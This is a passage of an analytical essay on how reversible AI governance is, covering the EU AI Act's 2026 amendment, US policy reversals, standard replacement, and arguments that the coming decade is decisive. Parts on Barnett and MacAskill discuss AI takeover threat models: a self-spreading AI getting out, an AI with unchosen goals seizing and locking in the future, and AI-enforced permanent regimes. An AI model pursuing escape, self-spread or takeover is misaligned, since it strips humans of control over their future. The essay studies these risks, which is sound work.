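Biden's order fits this scheme because its text was specific and a president could revoke it with one signature. The export controls also fit, because they give officials wide discretion. The state compute thresholds fit less well. A figure of 10²⁶ leaves nothing to interpret and only a legislature can change it, so under the scheme we would expect reformers to add rules beside it. So far, legislators have mostly let the thresholds drift, leaving the number unchanged as algorithms improve. The scheme is also easier to apply once the outcome is known, because nobody has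 a standard way to measure discretion or blocking power beforehand.

### Crises and the institutions they work through

The gradual routes are slow or partial wherever many actors can block a change. A crisis can temporarily weaken the opposition, because leaders who normally resist a reform start to fear being blamed for not making it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, partly because the United States and China put national advantage first. They think rapid progress may have to wait for an AI disaster, and they want governments to be ready if one happens.

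Their best example of successful reform is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, which gave governments a common interest, and experts understood how the losses were spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. New international rules on bank capital followed.

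In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the government then centralised how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. At most, WannaCry strengthened an existing agreement about which targets are off limits. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping states to clarify those limits, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015.

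COVID-19 did far more damage than either but led to less reform, so the size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how much reform will follow. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization had no enforcement power, governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the Pandemic Agreement that eventually followed leaves critical commitments non-binding or missing.

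Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mandates, forums and emergency procedures but "rarely create them from scratch". They expect lasting reform mainly when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers, respected experts already work in the field, and some body for coordination exists. Their recommendations would supply what AI governance lacks:

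- Diplomats should draft treaties now, in modules that governments can combine to suit the crisis, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. American officials had drafted an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016.
- Governments should give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it. They should also decide in advance what would trigger emergency powers, and keep those powers under judicial and public scrutiny.
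- Developers should build ways to shut down or restrict a model quickly.
- Governments should set up confidential channels with one another and with AI companies, and rehearse how they would explain a crisis to the public.
- International institutions should help poorer countries prepare, so that they have a say in the rules that follow.

Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often crises lead to reform. But the main finding fit events three months after publication, when American officials responded to Anthropic's Mythos model through existing export controls and an existing agency, the NSA. They acted alone, much as Britain did after WannaCry.

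Responding to a crisis through existing institutions also strengthens them, so a crisis can reopen some questions and settle others. Poorer countries, for example, had little influence on the financial rules written after the 2008 crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues think this exclusion helped entrench inequalities that persist today.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Legislators can also decide in advance when to reopen a rule by including a sunset clause, which makes the rule lapse on a set date unless they renew it. Normally the people who want change have to get past every veto point, but when a rule is about to lapse, its supporters have to. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because its supporters couldn't get a renewal passed.

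Renewal can also become routine. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020.

The EU's AI Act contains a much weaker kind of expiry. The Commission holds several powers to adjust the Act, including its compute threshold, for five years from 1 August 2024. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the member states object. An ordinary sunset clause would end them unless lawmakers acted to extend them.

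Legislators relied on compulsory reviews for the Act as a whole. These reviews require officials to examine rules but not to change them. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets the timetable. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, including whether Europe needs a separate AI agency.

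The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), reports that most member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the AI Act's list of banned practices, largely because they had so little experience of it. The Commission also sorted 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and around 30% merited closer analysis. The review found one clear gap in the Act, which didn't ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

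Legislators closed that gap within weeks, but through an amendment already under negotiation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several campaign groups, criticizes them for adding the ban at the last minute when the Act had its own procedure for reviewing banned practices. That procedure is slow: the Commission's May 2026 report covered evidence only up to a year earlier, and any new ban still requires a legislative amendment. The review probably had little to do with the ban, though it reached the same conclusion.

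### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act just before its main duties would have applied. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

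| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

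The regulation's preamble blames late standards and the late creation of national authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act as a parliamentary adviser, thinks the delay in creating the authorities mattered more. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that companies can show compliance without a harmonised standard, but the law can't work without an enforcement structure. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of a trade association for testing companies said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until those states named them, private testing bodies could not get the official status they needed.

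The Commission first proposed that the duties for listed uses apply six months after it confirmed that enough standards and other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, either the duties will apply without them or legislators will have to amend the law again.

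Some of the Act's substance changed too. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure it. AI in machinery moves from the Act's general rules to machinery law, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements there by August 2028. A system no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience or efficiency. The AI Office gained sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also gained powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

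The Act kept its overall design. It still sorts AI by risk, relies on harmonised standards, and uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models. Companies must still publicly register a system used in a high-risk field, even if they decide that the system itself is not high-risk. The Commission had wanted to abolish that duty, and AlgorithmWatch counts keeping it as a success, though companies now have to disclose less.

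The delay could have a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells even one unit of a model in November 2027 can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. The problem is limited because developers update most AI software often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old designs.

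### Flexible law or frozen structure

The amendment is evidence of flexibility. Despite the EU's many veto points, its institutions took under eight months to change a major law that was not yet two years old. They also banned a harmful practice that the original text did not cover.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay changes the Act's dates but leaves its structure mostly as it was. Raposo writes that a later deadline "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain" and doesn't fix the Act's main problems, which lie in its design. The same standards have to suit healthcare, policing and education, few testing bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once, and only a few developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the compute threshold.

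AlgorithmWatch and its partners worry that the Act is too easy to reopen. If legislators are willing to revise a law before it applies, companies can treat the years of implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike.

Postponement was easier than redesign, probably because of the deadline. If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have applied in August 2026 without most of the standards and, in many countries, without a working authority. Few people wanted that. No deadline forced legislators to agree on a new design, and the critics want different things, since Raposo asks for simpler rules and AlgorithmWatch for stronger protection. The amendment is therefore good evidence that the EU can move an impractical date, but weaker evidence that it can redesign the Act. Redesign will be harder after December 2027, because companies will have paid to comply and testing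 bodies will be earning money from the existing procedures.

### What outlived the American reversals

American policy changed faster because so much of it rested on executive action. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the duty to report large training runs, and the Commerce Department never finished the permanent reporting rule it had proposed the previous September. State law still uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

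Much of the routine administration also survived. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI. The new instructions kept each agency's chief AI officer and its published list of AI uses, and still required agencies to test the riskiest systems and assess their effects.

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed inside NIST, but officials told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. It kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. This was closer to conversion than to replacement, because the new leadership could use the same technical staff and contacts for a narrower mission.

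Some measures were withdrawn before they had any effect. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Commerce Department dropped it in May, two days before companies had to start complying. Older restrictions on sales to China stayed in place.

Trump's order of June 2026 revived part of what the first revocation had ended. Biden had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, whereas Trump's order asks them to voluntarily provide the model itself before release.

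Across these cases, duties on companies were the easiest part to remove. Definitions, technical staff and working relationships lasted longer, probably because they placed little burden on companies and a new administration could use them for its own aims.

### Replacing a technical standard

A technical standard is usually slower to replace than a presidential order, which can be revoked in a day, because engineers usually have to keep the old standard working during the transition. They are still replacing the internet's addressing system, Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), which dates from 1981 and allows 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. Engineers saw that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, which allows 2¹²⁸. The central stock of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Thirty years after the first IPv6 specification, Google found that only about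 half of its users connected over IPv6.

A device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate with one that has only an IPv4 address unless something translates between them, so early adopters of IPv6 had to run both systems and gained little until others followed. Engineers also developed network address translation, which lets a whole household or company share one IPv4 address. Converters often help a new standard compete, but this one extended the life of IPv4 by making the switch to IPv6 much less urgent.

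Cryptographers managed a quicker retirement for SHA-1, a hash function that NIST issued in 1995. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. Websites' security certificates relied on SHA-1, and were safe only as long as nobody could produce two files with the same fingerprint. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published a method that would find such a pair much faster than trying possibilities at random. The retirement then went in stages:

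- After 2013, NIST no longer allowed federal agencies to create digital signatures with SHA-1.
- From January 2016, certificate companies stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites.
- In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began to reject the certificates that remained.
- In February 2017, researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced the first pair of files with matching fingerprints.
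- In December 2022, NIST told agencies to remove the last uses by the end of 2030.

SHA-1 was easier to replace than IPv4 because security software already let two computers choose among several hash functions, and a stronger family of them, SHA-2, had been available since 2002. A few browser makers could also push websites to switch, since a site whose certificate they rejected would lose visitors. Certificates expire after a few years, so website owners had to get new ones anyway. Git, a program that most software developers use to track changes, had no similar group that could push its users to switch, and it still used SHA-1 by default in 2025. Even for websites, twelve years passed between Wang's attack and the browsers' refusal to accept SHA-1 certificates, which is a long time in AI.

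Some AI standards already have features that would help manage their retirement. The Model Context Protocol gives each version a date, and two programs agree on a version when they connect. When the European Commission cites a revised harmonised standard, it can set a date after which the old version no longer gives a presumption of conformity. This would put pressure on companies, much as the browser makers put pressure on websites. Neither feature helps if there is no good successor, and compute thresholds still lack one.

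### Early reversals and later lock-in

The frequent reversals of AI rules since 2023 are evidence against the idea that the first rules become permanent as soon as they are adopted. But most of these reversals were the easiest kind to make. American officials undid executive actions, and the EU postponed duties that had not yet started. Few companies had built their business around either. Early reversals are also what we would expect if lock-in comes later, as people adapt to the rules.

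Three years is also a short record. If an arrangement has a 10% chance of becoming locked in each year, the chance that it is still open is about 73% (0.9³) after three years but only about 35% after ten. Most arrangements are still open in 2026, but that is only weak evidence that they will stay open through the mid-2030s.

Repeated reversals may encourage lock-in. Companies that prepared for rules that then changed or disappeared have reason to ask for more stable ones, and their critics have reason to want protections that the next president can't revoke. Both could support a federal statute, which would be hard to repeal because of the many veto points in the legislative process.

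## Why some analysts call the coming decade decisive

Governments can still change most of their AI rules in 2026. Analysts who call the coming decade decisive expect this to become much harder, for one or more of three reasons:

- People are still setting up the institutions that govern AI, and early choices will shape later ones.
- Governments may lose the practical ability to restrain AI development, even if they come to agree that they should.
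- Advanced AI may let whoever holds power make their institutions last indefinitely.

These claims have different premises, so an analyst can accept one and reject the others. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can still think that young institutions deserve care. The ten-year period comes mostly from forecasts of AI progress rather than from any of these claims, and those forecasts moved sharply in the autumn of 2026.

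### Institutions that are still taking shape

The claim about young institutions needs the fewest assumptions about AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, a 2025 analysis from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, supports it largely by comparing the speed of legislation with the speed of AI development. The EU took over three years to pass the AI Act. According to estimates the analysis cites, developers were using four to five times more training compute each year and algorithms were becoming about three times more efficient, which together multiplied effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. At 12 times a year, a model built at the end of a three-year legislative process has about 1,700 times the effective compute of one built at the start.

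This makes today's choices especially important only if governments still have basic frameworks and safety standards to set, the first ones tend to last, and good ones get harder to introduce as people come to rely on AI. The first premise is safe to assume, since the AI Act leaves out much of defence, employment and the concentration of power. Freitas-Groff's finding that laws often survive for a century supports the second. The third is weaker, because wide use of AI can also create demand for rules. Wilkinson and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations both suggest that serious international cooperation may not happen until after bad incidents, in which case the best opportunity for a treaty could come later.

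The think tank also warns that the AI Act may have been premature and could commit European institutions to a path that doesn't fit how AI develops. Acting quickly therefore also risks lock-in. In the same analysis, the think tank predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend, and the changes of 2026 only partly contradict this.

To show that the next ten years will matter more than the ten after that, analysts have to identify something that will no longer be possible once the first decade is over. Taking care with early choices is good advice, and Collingridge said much the same in 1980, but it applies to any young technology and doesn't show that this decade matters more than the next.

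### Losing the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines whether major governments could still restrain the most advanced AI development if they came to believe that it posed unacceptable risks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI.

The answer depends on what restraint would involve. Barnett assumes an international agreement with these parts:

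- States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They gather all but small clusters of AI chips into data centres, and monitor the chips there to check that nobody uses them for banned training.
- They track the production of new chips, so that these go only to monitored data centres.
- They restrict research that would weaken the compute limit.
- They let other states verify all of this.

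Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models. The agreement focuses on training because training is easier to monitor. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Nobody can reliably prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy of a model. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to supervise far more hardware. Barnett's term "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

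He then lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option, in four groups, and rates how reversible each would be:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | People find ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| The compute limit | Algorithms keep improving; new methods make training compute less important | Developers can train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
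| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an AI that can operate and spread by itself gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |

All five of the worst ratings concern knowledge or software. Engineers can't forget a more efficient training method, and nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied. The reversible problems mostly depend on decisions that people could change later.

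A reversible problem can still lead to an irreversible one. In Barnett's chart of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. For example, states could refuse inspections for five years and then change their minds, but a model one of them trained in the meantime would still exist.

Barnett's sources give estimates of how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, ranging from 3 times to 60 times. A thousandfold reduction would take about 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest. Both are within a decade, but the slowest rate would leave much more time to negotiate a treaty.

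Some conditions still favour restraint. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and companies keep publishing research on training AI models across separate sites.

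The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no formal method for assigning them. His institute also considers the danger severe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that the current course is likely to end in catastrophe, and they favour building an "Off Switch" that would lead to an international halt. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could still want governments to keep the option of a halt, as long as the drawbacks of keeping it are small. Barnett says they are, but some of his proposals have a drawback that he doesn't weigh. He would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large companies, which would make those companies more powerful.

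Barnett's claim is also limited to rules that require comprehensive monitoring of chips. He acknowledges that rules based on legal liability or on companies' safety reports don't need it. California could still enforce SB 53 after a global training limit had become unworkable, though it would have no way to stop AI development elsewhere.

### Institutions that AI could enforce

The claim that AI could make institutions permanent comes mainly from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, goes through their argument with the example of a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It would take four steps:

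1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that the system understands the text and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it. It could run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police AI could obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building forces that don't obey.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
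4. Reload the original from time to time and have it check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still hold to their first goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution, instead of relying on judges to interpret it.

Each step deals with a reason past regimes changed. Founders died, their successors reinterpreted the rules, soldiers rebelled, and wars or fires destroyed records. Copying is the easiest part to check. If each copy had a 1% chance of random damage between inspections, and the copies failed independently, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. But copies protect only against random damage. Every copy would preserve any mistake the designers made in the original goals.

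The first two steps are harder. Designers would have to know how to give an AI a goal that stays fixed and that it interprets sensibly in situations they never imagined. An AGI built in 2035 would eventually have to apply its constitution to technologies and kinds of people that didn't exist then. It could refuse all change, which might ruin the society it governs, or use its judgement, which would then matter more than the text.

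This premise conflicts with a common reason for wanting governments to be able to stop AI development, which is the expectation that companies won't know how to align very capable systems. If that expectation is right, nobody can build an AI that reliably guards a constitution. An AI with goals that nobody chose might still take over and lock in the future, which MacAskill counts as another event with lasting effects.

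Lock-in doesn't require a single world power. One country could achieve it within its own borders for as long as it could defend itself. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would take a much better understanding of how AI models work than anyone has now, but MacAskill thinks some such treaties would be good for both sides because they could prevent wars.

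MacAskill adds several other mechanisms for lock-in. People in power might stop their own ageing, or design successors who share their values. Progress might slow once scientists have invented nearly everything worth inventing, which would remove a major cause of upheaval. If defence became far easier than attack, whoever held territory at that point could keep it. He thinks all this could happen within decades of AGI because AI would greatly speed up research.

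### How short-term power could extend itself

According to MacAskill, a regime doesn't need the means to last forever when it first takes power. A world government that can very probably hold on for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to develop the means to last another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone builds an AI that can enforce a constitution.

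Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in each stage, it would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of surviving ten stages (10,230 years), and it would be almost certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill's argument depends on something like the second case, in which every extension of power makes the next one safer. Better surveillance and forecasting could have this effect, but quarrels among the rulers or a foreign rival with the same tools could prevent it.

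He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third, in expectation, this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. The estimate is also an average over many ways the century could go. It could mean there is a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century, and otherwise nothing is.

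MacAskill offers the figure as a personal judgement and shows no calculation. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, so the estimate depends heavily on mechanisms like AI-enforced institutions. It also covers a century rather than a decade, but it bears on the nearer term because he believes AGI will most likely arrive within about twenty years.

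To guide action, MacAskill's argument requires both that an effect persist and that people today can predict whether it will make the distant future better or worse. They plausibly can for a cruel dictatorship, but it is much less clear that they can for the rules of a space treaty or the details of an AI constitution, which better-informed people might later want to write differently.

### AI-led research and the forecasts in late 2026

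The timing in both arguments depends on forecasts of AI progress. In August 2025 MacAskill cited the public forecasting website Metaculus, which then put the chance of AGI (on one definition) at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Barnett doesn't give a date, but he lists the race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

The best recent evidence on that race comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused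 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers useful information.

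A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

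rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same computing power, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to this estimate. Cotra stresses the estimate's uncertainty, and thinks that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

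The main question is whether the acceleration will compound. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of METR's central conclusions was that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz finds the conclusions alarming but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Evidence from eleven weeks at one company could easily fail to reveal a shortage of chips or experimental data that will matter only next year.

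The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines several times in 2026. The table follows its forecasts, with the earlier Metaculus figure for comparison:

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Metaculus | AGI, on one definition | 77% by 2045 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
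| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the group's contributors to the update | The same | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | The same contributors | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

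The group's record suggests caution about any exact date. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, but the group has been wrong in both directions within a year. Less than three months before the November update, its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration as METR's figures implied, and the forecasters couldn't settle on why it had been wrong. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Five simple extrapolations, which don't all use independent data, still put the automation of AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

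If these forecasts are right, the decisive period is much shorter than a decade. An AI that can replace the best human AI researchers could probably help build dangerous successors, so developing it would itself be nearly irreversible on Barnett's definition. Such an AI could be developed before the EU's rules for high-risk AI take effect in December 2027. But governments could easily have until the 2040s on the Metaculus figures from 2025. In either case, MacAskill's argument allows more time than Barnett's, because someone would still have to align the AI, give it control of armies and police, and defeat or outlast their rivals.

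### Politicians and the tipping point

Heads of government have begun to use similar language. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which it might improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). In the official announcement, he urged countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

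Burnham wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Prime Minister Burnham's warning is weak evidence about when AI will improve itself, since he relies on much the same experts and companies as everybody else, but it is better evidence about politics. Several of Barnett's pathways consist of governments being unwilling to act, and he rates these as the most reversible. However, governments can agree far more easily on a principle that humans must stay in control than on inspections of one another's data centres.

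### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued against the idea of permanent institutions. In the review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he accepted that AI could be immortal but denied that this would keep its values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan either, he argued, and their values change a great deal. Software can last forever in principle, but in practice it "rots" as people alter it and the systems around it.

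Immortality would not let anyone take over the world. Hanson pointed out that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, and that bacteria, which biologists until recently considered immortal, compete all the time. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a power that both keeps its values stable and defeats everyone else. Hanson thought the only scenario that came close to producing one was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he considered that unlikely.

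*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the point about values. It proposes that a regime could store an AI unchanged and use it to correct the versions in daily use, which a nation can't do with its founders. Nobody has tried this with a system that also has to govern. MacAskill's later essay also relies less on one sudden takeover, because it allows for separate countries that are each secure within their own borders. The evidence from Anthropic makes rapid self-improvement more plausible than it looked in 2022, but a doubling in the pace of research at one of several competing companies is still far short of one AI outpacing all its competitors.

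Hanson also criticised MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill wanted institutions that would limit competition between cultures and give humanity time to reflect before it settled on any values. He called this a "lock-in paradox", because preventing a worse lock-in would require locking in some institutions. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze the world's values, probably faster than competition would. Barnett's agreement raises a similar worry, because governments that could monitor all the large computing centres would be better able to stop dangerous training and also to keep advanced AI for themselves.

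### Competition as a source of change

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, answered an earlier version of this criticism from the same blog. He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and he regarded lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. He thought technology could remove most causes of change within a society, including death, natural disasters and limits on what a government can observe. He thought it was less likely to remove competition between societies, because rivals with advanced technology could still attack one another.

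Karnofsky saw three ways in which even this competition might end:

- The first developer of AI that automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, and face no serious rival.
- The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the territory and resources available to them, perhaps with enforceable commitments.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

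If competition survived, it could still make the future predictable, because the most ambitious and aggressive societies might gradually take over, whatever their founders had wanted. Karnofsky also pointed out that an open society can choose lock-in at any time but may never get to reconsider that choice. Over a long enough period, even a small yearly chance of choosing lock-in adds up, unless people deliberately protect the openness. He said he was far from confident in this reasoning and that most of his larger argument would hold without it.

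The first of his three conditions looks doubtful now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors, and a lead of several months has not yet given any of them lasting dominance. The condition could become more realistic if gains from AI-led research compound, because a six-month lead would then represent much more progress than it does today.

Ordinary political conflict could change the course of events even earlier. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from humans, because the people in them hardly resist. Such scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that slow them down. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements to form, so trends may branch or reverse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The criticism applies to anyone who simply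 extends a graph of AI progress, though it is not aimed at Barnett, who lists war, public opinion and company lobbying among his pathways.

Jedlička also argues that expecting a turning point can cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour about a bank can start a run on it. Calling the decade decisive could have this effect. Barnett notes that states which expect a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the ban harder to enforce. But expecting a turning point might also lead governments to start talks they would otherwise have put off.

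### Earlier moments that seemed decisive

People have called earlier moments decisive too. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. No such authority has become possible since, so Baruch was probably right that this option was available only briefly, if at all.

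But governments later built weaker controls, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed below ten. The warning may have been exaggerated, or it may have helped to prevent what it predicted, which makes such warnings hard to evaluate.

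Some moments have been decisive for institutions. In 1945 the founders of the UN gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto, including a veto over amendments to the charter. The same five seats remain, although the government in Beijing took over China's in 1971 and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's in 1991. Members did add four elected seats in the 1960s. Nobody has a full list of the moments that people have called decisive, so nobody can calculate how often those claims were right.

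Predictions about AI have a poor long-run record. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. That failure is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence against forecasts made in 2026, which can draw on measurements of AI systems that already do research.

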